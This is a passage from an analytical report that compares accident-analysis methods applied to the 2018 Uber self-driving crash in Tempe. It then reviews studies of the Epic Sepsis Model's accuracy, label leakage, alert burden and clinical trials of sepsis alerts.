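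Stanton names other weaknesses. An AcciMap shows decisions but not the factors that shaped them, and it has no specific place for what people perceived or understood. It also lacks a standard list of causes, so the result depends on the analyst's judgment and is hard to combine with results from other accidents.

### FRAM: ordinary variation that combines

A FRAM analysis starts from the activities in a job, which Hollnagel calls functions. The analyst describes each function by six aspects. The last column of this table lists them for the operator's task of watching the road, using facts from the NTSB's final report.

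| Aspect | Meaning | Watching the road in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The view ahead of the car |
| Output | What the function produces | A decision to take over or to let the software drive |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can work | The operator's eyes are on the road |
| Resource | What the function uses | Attention, some of which the tablet also demanded |
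| Control | What regulates the function | Training, the ban on phones, and supervision |
| Time | When the function must happen and how long it can take | Two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding |

The analyst links functions by matching the output of one to an aspect of another. For example, the software's classification of an object was an input to its prediction of the object's path. The analyst then describes how each function varies in normal work, looks for variations that could reinforce one another, and finally suggests ways to monitor or reduce them.

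Several things that went wrong in Tempe were probably harmless on most trips. A change in an object's classification matters little if the object stays out of the car's way. An operator can safely look down for a moment if the software is driving correctly, and a one-second pause before emergency braking is useful when the alarm is false. On the night of the crash, the changes of classification delayed the software in recognizing the danger, the pause used up most of the remaining time, and the operator was looking down. The operator's phone use can be described as variation in normal work because Uber had already caught other operators doing the same, so it was a known part of how the work was done.

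Stanton's FRAM analysis of the crash has 13 functions, and he judged that seven did not work as safe operation required. Three of these were the pedestrian's: reading the sign, finding a safe place to cross and checking for traffic. The others, going by his description, were classifying obstacles, warning the driver, monitoring the road and controlling the vehicle. The total means little on its own, since an analyst who split "control vehicle" into steering and braking would get a different number. Stanton also identifies functions that failed but says little about how their variations combined, which is the main idea behind FRAM.

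All 13 functions took place in the car or on the street, and none covered Uber's management or the government. Stanton lists this as a limitation of FRAM, but it seems to result at least partly from where he stopped his analysis. He acknowledges that an analyst can include any level in any method, and says he compared what the methods typically cover and explicitly guide analysts to include. The six aspects would have allowed him to add a function called "supervise operators". Its input would have been the recordings from the cars, and its output would have helped regulate how operators watched the road.

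### How the experts rated the methods

Stanton and two other human factors experts, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, then rated all eight methods. The table gives some of their ratings for the three methods above and for fault tree analysis, an older technique. An analyst using a fault tree works backward from the accident and uses "and" and "or" gates to show which combinations of events would produce it.

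| Criterion | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Suitability for road accidents | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Complexity | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Time needed | Low | High | High | Medium |
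| Training needed | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

The experts also compared the methods against seven principles of how accidents happen, which Stanton drew from Rasmussen's work. According to these principles, an accident has several contributing factors and involves several actors. The factors interact, decisions at one level affect the others, and communication and feedback between levels are poor. Performance drifts from safe to unsafe over time, and events that would be harmless separately coincide to trigger the accident. AcciMap covered six of the seven principles, more than any other method. It missed the drift, which is difficult to show in a static diagram. Only AcciMap and CAST were judged to cover every level of the system. Stanton recommended AcciMap to the foundation.

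That was a reasonable choice for an organization that needed to train new investigators quickly, but the ratings are weak evidence that AcciMap is the best method in general. They are the opinions of three people, one of whom wrote the study. Stanton gives only a combined rating for each item, so readers cannot tell how much the experts agreed. All three had also co-written a book on a version of another method in the comparison, although that method did not rank first. The principles favor AcciMap because both came from Rasmussen, and Stanton acknowledges that its high score is "perhaps no surprise".

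The study is also limited because Stanton applied all eight methods to the same set of facts. It shows what each kind of diagram can represent, but not what an investigator using that method would have discovered. This particularly disadvantages CAST, since much of its value lies in prompting questions for people who are still available to answer them.

### Whether different analysts would agree

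A method is reliable to the extent that different analysts get the same results when they apply it to the same accident, and valid to the extent that those results are correct. A reliable method may still not be valid, because the analysts may all make the same mistake.

The experts marked CAST and FRAM "not applicable" for evidence of reliability and validity. The label is odd because it makes sense to ask whether any method is reliable. It probably means they had no evidence to rate, in which case the methods were untested rather than unreliable. The medium rating for AcciMap also deserves caution. Elsewhere in the same study, Stanton warns that AcciMap's lack of standard categories may make it less reliable, and he proposes a pilot project that would allow "early studies" of its reliability and validity.

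Fault tree analysis was the only one of the eight methods with high ratings for both, but it was also one of those that did not cover every level of the system. Stanton's fault tree for Tempe mostly contains events close to the crash, such as the operator's late intervention, and a few underlying conditions, such as eight-hour shifts. Analysts may find it easier to agree when they have fewer things to judge. If so, the methods that best uncover organizational causes may also give results that depend most on who uses them.

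Leveson introduced STAMP partly to make explanations of accidents "less subjective", so reliability matters to the case for system-wide analysis. Researchers could test whether STAMP achieves this by giving several teams the same case file, having each do its own CAST analysis, and comparing the causes and recommendations they produce. The published analyses of the Tempe crash cannot replace such a test because they used different methods and different records.

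### How the record changed the findings

Stanton thought later information about the crash was unlikely to change the nature of his comparison. He was probably right about ratings such as ease of use, but the final report changes several of the findings he produced with the methods.

The largest change is to his conclusion that the failures in the control structure were mainly about control and not feedback. Uber neglected its recordings of operators, as the final report documented, which is a clear feedback failure. It also kept no records of the reviews it did carry out. Operators regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but this had not led Uber to build that hazard into the software's goals. An analyst repeating the CAST exercise with the final report would probably give feedback a much larger place. CAST analysts can find such problems when their records contain them.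 A May 2025 CAST study of US Navy sailors during major ship overhauls, included in MIT's list of STAMP work, reported shortcomings in feedback, resources and oversight.

Two other differences are smaller but affect several of the eight analyses. Stanton wrote that the software tried to use Volvo's emergency braking and could not because Uber's engineers had disabled it to avoid an erratic ride. This treats Uber's own emergency braking and the separate Volvo system as one. The Volvo system was off because the two conflicted technically. Stanton's advice to leave it on was sound, but he did not mention that Uber would have had to resolve this conflict first. He also wrote that there was no street lighting and recommended improving it, whereas the NTSB found that streetlights lit the road.

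Because Stanton used the same facts throughout, the mistake about the brakes appears in one analysis after another. Different methods can support one another's findings only to the extent that they draw on independent evidence, so a reader would be wrong to take this repetition as confirmation.

### Macrae's five domains of risk

*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on a much larger record of 48 documents about the crash. Eighteen came from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber's safety reviews and company blog, and 23 from the press. Macrae labeled every relevant fact in them, grouped the labels into broader concepts and compared the result with existing theories of accidents. This process, called qualitative coding, produced 24 patterns of failure in five domains. The table gives one example from each domain.

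| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts of the system depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without first passing a set of track tests |
| Organizational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | Uber had not defined what safety expertise its key staff needed |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | In the three weeks before the crash, a human reportedly had to take over every one to three miles |
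| Epistemic | What the organization knows and fails to learn | Staff reportedly took days to review near misses, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Staff reportedly could not halt testing when they had a safety concern |

Much of what is new in this analysis comes from the press reports. According to one, a manager recommended a few days before the crash that Uber "not drive the cars more than is necessary". He was concerned that the cars were producing incidents faster than staff could review and learn from them. Macrae concludes from this that companies should expand testing only as fast as they can analyze the results. This is more specific than the usual call for a better safety culture, and a regulator could check whether a company was following it.

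Press reports also suggest why Uber limited emergency braking. In November 2017, the company reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it removed the software's emergency braking. Uber reportedly justified this on safety grounds, since sudden braking can surprise other drivers. But the unit's leaders were also reportedly trying to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was considering closing the unit and was due to take a test ride. If this account is correct, cultural pressure within the company influenced the software's design. A test could have revealed the braking limit but not this reason for it. The sequence of events is less certain than the NTSB's findings because Macrae relies largely on one journalist's reporting for it.

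His domains overlap, so the 24 patterns should not be counted as 24 causes. The one-second pause appears in the structural domain because it allowed a small problem to grow, and in the technological domain because it made the car less responsive. The removal of the second operator appears in the organizational, epistemic and cultural domains. Another researcher could reasonably have sorted the facts differently.

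Macrae calls his framework provisional because he built it from a single case, but he suggests how it might apply to others. One example is a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk than those without. This pattern was real in the data because the hospital had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better. Macrae suggests that the case may be an instance of "hazard masking", one of his technological patterns. He puts the Uber software's loss of tracking history in the same category, but the two problems have little in common in practice, and explaining the pneumonia ratings requires knowing how the hospital treated its patients.

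### A checklist that exposed a missing investigation

Sanjeev Appicharla, a British consultant, wrote *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2024) for a working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering. The study used the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a large chart of standard questions. The analyst identifies a harmful flow of energy, the people exposed to it and the barriers that should have kept them apart, then examines the management processes behind each barrier. Any item that fell short is marked "less than adequate". Appicharla combined MORT with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defense line up.

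In Tempe, the harmful energy came from the moving car, and the pedestrian and the operator were exposed to it. Appicharla found inadequate barriers at many levels, including federal policy, Arizona's oversight, Uber's engineering processes and its monitoring of operators. Most of this matches the NTSB's findings, as expected from a desk study that relied mainly on the final report.

The more useful result came from the chart's branch on technical knowledge. Filling it in requires knowing why the software misclassified Herzberg, and Appicharla observed that the NTSB had not asked Uber for information about its machine-learning algorithms or training data. An AcciMap drawn from the same report would omit any cause the investigators never examined, and readers would have no reason to notice the omission. A standard list of questions makes such gaps easier to see. This gap also shows that an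 investigation can trace causes up to the state government and still overlook one inside the model.

Appicharla's explanations for the failures are less convincing. He attributes many of them to cognitive biases in regulators, engineers and even the NTSB. For example, he says state testing rules differ because policymakers tended to overlook what did not readily come to mind. He did not interview any of these people, so he could not distinguish bias from a lack of money, staff or legal authority. A CAST analyst would have to find out what the policymakers knew and wanted before accepting that explanation.

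### Choosing a method

CAST is most useful to investigators who can still interview people and request records. Its questions about what each person knew, and why their decision made sense to them, help investigators decide whom to interview and what to ask. It is less useful to outsiders who have only a published report, because they often have to guess at the answers.

AcciMap is well suited to deciding who should act after an accident because it shows a city's planners, a company's managers and a national regulator on one page. It is also quick to learn. Appicharla reports that Read and colleagues used it in 2022 to study accidents involving automated vehicles. Combining many AcciMaps requires an agreed list of categories, and Stanton recommended that the foundation develop one.

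FRAM is better for questions about how a job works on an ordinary day, such as how test operators divide their attention between the road and a tablet. Answering these questions requires observing many trips that end safely, which crash reports seldom describe. For the narrower question of which combinations of technical faults could cause a collision, a fault tree is simpler and, according to Stanton's ratings, has better evidence behind it. MORT's standard questions can help a reviewer check what an investigation left out.

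## Hospital records: how the Epic Sepsis Model performed and how often it alerted

When hospital software scores every patient, researchers can compare thousands of scores with what happened afterwards, whereas crash investigators reconstruct a single event. Researchers have made this comparison repeatedly for sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses.

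Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use, and in 2018 it added the Epic Sepsis Model to that software. The model is a logistic regression that multiplies items from the patient's record, including antibiotic orders, by fixed weights and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations. The software recalculates each patient's score every 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, chose 6.

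### What the Michigan study counted

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of adults admitted between December 2018 and October 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the 27,697 patients had 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552, or about 7%, involved sepsis.

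The study's main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic's information sheet had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an announcement by the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI.

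At Michigan's threshold, the model's alerts classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly. A system that never alerted would have been correct for 93%. MedCity News (2021) wrote that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that figure measures something other than the share classified correctly.

The model produced an alert in 18% of hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The other numbers in this table are calculated, and most are approximate because the 18% is rounded.

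| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert caught a third of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions gives 15 patients for what sounds like the same policy, but the counts in the table fit the university's figure of eight. The newsletter also reports that if staff had re-evaluated patients at every high score, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

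Clinicians had already recognized many of the 843 sepsis cases that the alert caught. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". That wording suggests 7% of the missed patients, but Epic put the number at 183, which is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. If that figure is right, clinicians had already recognized nearly four in five of the cases the alert caught, and only about one in 38 flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis that they might otherwise have missed.

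### Why most of the alerts were false

Three quantities determine how many alerts are right. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that get an alert, the false-alarm rate is the share of other hospitalizations that get one, and prevalence is how common sepsis is among all of them. The share of alerts that are right is then:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

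In Michigan, the model's sensitivity was 33%, its false-alarm rate was about 17%, and sepsis prevalence was 6.6%. Of every 1,000 hospitalizations, 66 involved sepsis, and the model alerted on 22 of them. It also alerted on about 158 of the 934 without sepsis. False alerts outnumbered true ones by seven to one mainly because hospitalizations without sepsis were 14 times as common as those with it. If 200 of the 1,000 had involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have produced 66 true alerts and 135 false ones, so one alert in three would have been correct.

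Hospitals can set the model's alert threshold, though they cannot control how common sepsis is among their patients. Raising the threshold removes some false alerts but also some true ones. Jercich reports that Epic focused on the threshold in its reply to the study. The company said that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases. It said that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that every hospital had to tune the model before using it.

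This reply explains some of the false alerts but not the main result, an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan used it for its own alerts.

Epic's better argument was that the model was meant to find cases that are hard to recognize. Finding 183 such patients in under a year at one medical center could be worth a good deal of staff time. Whether that justifies evaluating about 6,900 flagged hospitalizations depends on how long each evaluation takes and whether clinicians act on it.

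Epic also said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, while the researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Both could be true if hospitals that bought the software could see documents that outside researchers could not.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise because hospitals bill for sepsis in different ways, though he said its analysis was not wrong. He also said that Epic had in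 effect trained the model to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, and that clinicians miss some cases.

The model's inputs made this problem worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, takes a blood sample for culture and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and raises the score, and the software alerts the doctor to a patient she is already treating. In a retrospective test, this alert counts as a success if it comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

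*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra, Wiens and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The researchers took the highest score from each hospitalization, then repeated the calculation without scores that came too late to be useful. The strictest version excluded every score that came after an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood during sepsis.

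| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The ranking was no better than chance once the researchers removed scores that could reflect what clinicians had already done. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The 2021 result is best read against the 0.62 in the middle row. Kamran and colleagues, who include Singh, compare it with that figure rather than with their 0.47, although the university's announcement described the 2021 study as leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

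Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay the record contains less information, which would hurt any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so leakage may explain only the difference. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without it typically stayed for more than three days and had many more chances to receive a high score.

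Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about timing. They found that the model was slower than two older checklists and missed more true cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. After the Kamran study, Epic replied that several organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic's objection is partly fair, because an alert that adds no new information might still speed up treatment by reminding a busy team, and an AUC cannot measure that. Researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the alert, as some trials have done.

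Every definition of sepsis depends at least partly on what clinicians do. Epic's revised model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, which researchers usually apply by looking for a culture and antibiotics ordered close together, along with signs of organ damage. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats never counts as a case, although an alert could help that patient most. The definition may also date sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time that Sepsis-3 assigned. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, an April 2026 study of a locally trained model, found that accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition.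 An AUC for sepsis means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used and which scores they left out.

### Alert volume in the first wave of COVID-19

The number of alerts can change even when the formula stays the same. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after each of four health systems admitted its first COVID-19 patient. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted no more than one alert per patient per day.

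From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the total number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% over the same period and was 23% two weeks later.

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14% and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how well the model fitted them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so they cannot separate these two explanations. They note that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals' sepsis procedures, which were built around bacterial infections, may not suit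 COVID-19.

Michigan Medicine turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many. In Leveson's terms, the feedback reached someone who could act on it, unlike the recordings of Uber's operators, which Uber neglected. But the feedback came from overloaded nurses, after alerts across the 24 hospitals had already risen sharply. A hospital that tracked its daily alert count could have noticed the change without waiting for complaints.

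Researchers often warn that alert volumes like these cause alert fatigue, in which staff ignore or dismiss alerts after many have proved false or useless. The warning is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A retrospective cohort study can estimate how many alerts staff receive and how many are false, but the scores and diagnoses do not show whether a nurse read an alert, dismissed it or checked the patient. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to record how staff responded and whether their responses got worse as alerts accumulated. The nurses' complaints in Michigan are evidence that the alerts were a burden, but they also suggest that the nurses were still noticing them.

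### Differences between hospitals

The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions, and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

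These characteristics tend to occur together, so with only nine hospitals, nobody can say which mattered most. As the arithmetic above shows, a higher sepsis rate makes each alert more likely to be right, all else being equal, but the model also ranked patients less well at the hospitals with more sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot predict its own results from its sepsis rate or from another hospital's AUC.

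### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust it using data from their own past patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model.

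Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had adjusted the new model to their own patients. For each system, they set the threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. The last column shows how many cases this removed.

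| Health system | Sepsis rate after exclusions | AUC | Threshold | Flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model is clearly better than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. At most 14% of the encounters the old model flagged involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. The original model had failed this kind of test at Michigan, although the two studies used different definitions and groups of patients.

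The alert burden is still heavy. Staff who wanted to catch sepsis in the next 12 hours would have faced 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Oregon had a lower AUC than MetroHealth but a larger share of correct flags, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. Michigan's threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis but only about 42% of all its sepsis cases, because the analysis excluded the 30% that had no reliable score in time. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the orders that were then counted as signs of sepsis. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

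In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version of the model without local adjustment on 31,951 hospitalizations while it ran silently. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. To assess what clinicians would experience from one alert to the next, they also judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By that measure, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They cite an earlier evaluation on 35,076 emergency department visits, which found an AUC of 0.90 per patient.

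Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, a common remedy for alert burden. The AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who eventually developed sepsis often triggered an alert too early for it to count, and muting then hid the alerts closer to the event. On a ward, staff would lose little if they watched the patient closely after the early alert, but if they dismissed it, muting would hide the alert they most needed. Wong and colleagues recommend muting along with bedside checks, and they note that muting reduces the number of alerts without making any of them more accurate.

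### What the three questions find

The model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and outside testing exposed this fault. The test needed only scores and patient outcomes, which every hospital using the model already had. Examining the training target could have exposed a second fault without any test. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis by when clinicians intervened, so the model was learning to reproduce their timing. The use of antibiotics as an input pointed to the same problem. The Tempe investigation had found no cause of this kind, but analyzing the sepsis model itself reveals much of what went wrong.

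Other causes lie with the hospitals. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis, which gives them a reason to adopt a tool, though Singh doubted that the original model would improve their ratings. Testing the model can show that a hospital's threshold is a poor choice, but neither testing nor the cohort studies show whether anyone at the hospital is responsible for checking the threshold or has the authority to turn the alerts off.

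Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised model. More than 100 organizations were still using the original model three years after Epic released its replacement.

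## Trials and fieldwork: what happened when clinicians used sepsis alerts

Several hospitals have compared patients treated with and without sepsis alerts to test whether the alerts help. Other researchers have studied what doctors and nurses did when an alert arrived.

### A randomized trial of Epic's score

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of Epic's original sepsis model in late 2019 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital system in Cleveland. The trial divided adults who came to the main emergency department into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. Epic's software scored patients in both groups. When a patient in one group reached the alert threshold, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and an emergency pharmacist received a notification. In the other group, the software recorded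 the alert without displaying it.

The trial covered 598 patients. The table includes further results that Tarabichi (2021) presented to Ohio hospitals in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect.

| Outcome | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
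| Median hours from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.039 |
| Median hours from alert to antibiotic order | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.043 |
| Median hours from order to first dose | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 31 (9.9%) | 17 (6.0%) | 0.077 |

This is reasonable evidence that the flag and the notification together got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner. The evidence that patients were healthier as a result is weaker. The measure of days alive and out of hospital combines deaths, length of stay and returns to hospital, none of which differed significantly on its own. The combined measure also correlated only weakly with time to antibiotics (−0.18), so faster treatment may explain little of the gain. Doctors did not give antibiotics to more patients, which is reassuring because rushed emergency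 staff can overuse them.

The time from order to dose is the most informative measure of workflow, because a sepsis prediction is of no further use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were visible still got the drug sooner after it was ordered, probably because of the pharmacists. Tarabichi credits them with speeding up both the ordering and the delivery of antibiotics.

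MetroHealth had also prepared for more than a year. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and data specialists ran the score silently for nine months and checked it against local outcomes. Before the trial, the hospital standardized its response to sepsis for all patients and trained its staff. The trial therefore measured what the flag and notification added in a department that was ready for them. A hospital that only switched on the alert might see no benefit. The trial also doesn't show how much the flag would have helped without the pharmacist.

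### Why a weak score could still help

These results seem to conflict with the Michigan study, in which Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis. They differ partly because MetroHealth gave the model an easier task. It used the score only in the emergency department, set the threshold at 5 instead of 6, and tested the score against a different outcome, suspected infection followed by death or at least three days in intensive care. The score flagged 89.5% of those cases, and 27% of its alerts were correct. It also flagged nearly a third of the patients who did not have that outcome, about twice the false-alarm rate at Michigan, so some of its sensitivity came from the lower threshold.

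The alert also fired rarely enough that pharmacists could respond to every one, even if most were false. In the silent test, it averaged fewer than 12 flags a day.

The two studies also measured different things. In a Case Western Reserve University announcement, Tarabichi said other researchers had assessed how the score "worked in isolation". Even when an alert gives a doctor no new information, it may still bring a pharmacist to the case. Timing mattered too, since only 54% of the silent alerts came before antibiotics. In the trial, the time saved was somewhat greater among patients whose alert came before antibiotics, with a median of 2.7 hours to antibiotics instead of 3.6.

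Both results can therefore be true, but the trial does not show that the score is accurate. It compared a visible alert with a hidden one and did not test Epic's model against another trigger. A simple checklist that notified the same pharmacist might have worked as well.

### TREWS and the doctors who confirmed its alerts

Five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system used a different model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When TREWS flags a patient, a doctor or other senior clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. Researchers can therefore see how clinicians responded, which they could not do in the studies of Epic's scores.

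Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in 2022. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Another review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cautions that the clinicians' responses were not randomized.

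The study has a serious limitation because confirming an alert means recording a judgment that the patient has sepsis. It therefore largely compares patients whose doctors recognized sepsis early with patients whose doctors did not, and the first group would probably have done better even without an alert. Adjustment can correct for differences the hospital recorded, such as age and vital signs, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

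In a companion preprint, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians more often dismissed correct alerts when patients lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or were severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed alerts more often in the evening and at night. Severe illness raises the risk of death however clinicians respond to the alert, and overstretched night staff may be slower at other tasks as well.

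The same preprint can be used to count where true cases dropped out:

| Stage | Patients with sepsis | Share of all sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Met the study's sepsis criteria | 9,805 | 100% |
| Flagged by TREWS | 8,033 | 82% |
| Alert evaluated by a clinician | about 7,600 | about 77% |
| Alert confirmed | 5,388 | 55% |

More sepsis cases were lost after the model raised an alert than because it failed to raise one. Not every dismissal was a mistake, however, because clinicians had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and some patients may have developed it later. A doctor could also dismiss an alert and still treat the infection. About half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who did not meet the study's criteria, so neither the clinicians' judgments nor the criteria are a perfect standard for assessing the other.

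Henry and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours when there had been many alerts in the previous day. The number of admissions made no significant difference, which suggests that the alerts themselves were the burden. But many alerts also mean many very sick patients, so the finding is not conclusive.

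Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, compared with 6% to 45% for similar tools in earlier studies. The alerts appeared in the record system clinicians already used, which may have helped. Accuracy may have helped too. TREWS flagged only 6.7% of patient encounters, and about a quarter of those involved sepsis, compared with 2.1% of encounters overall.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made the calls

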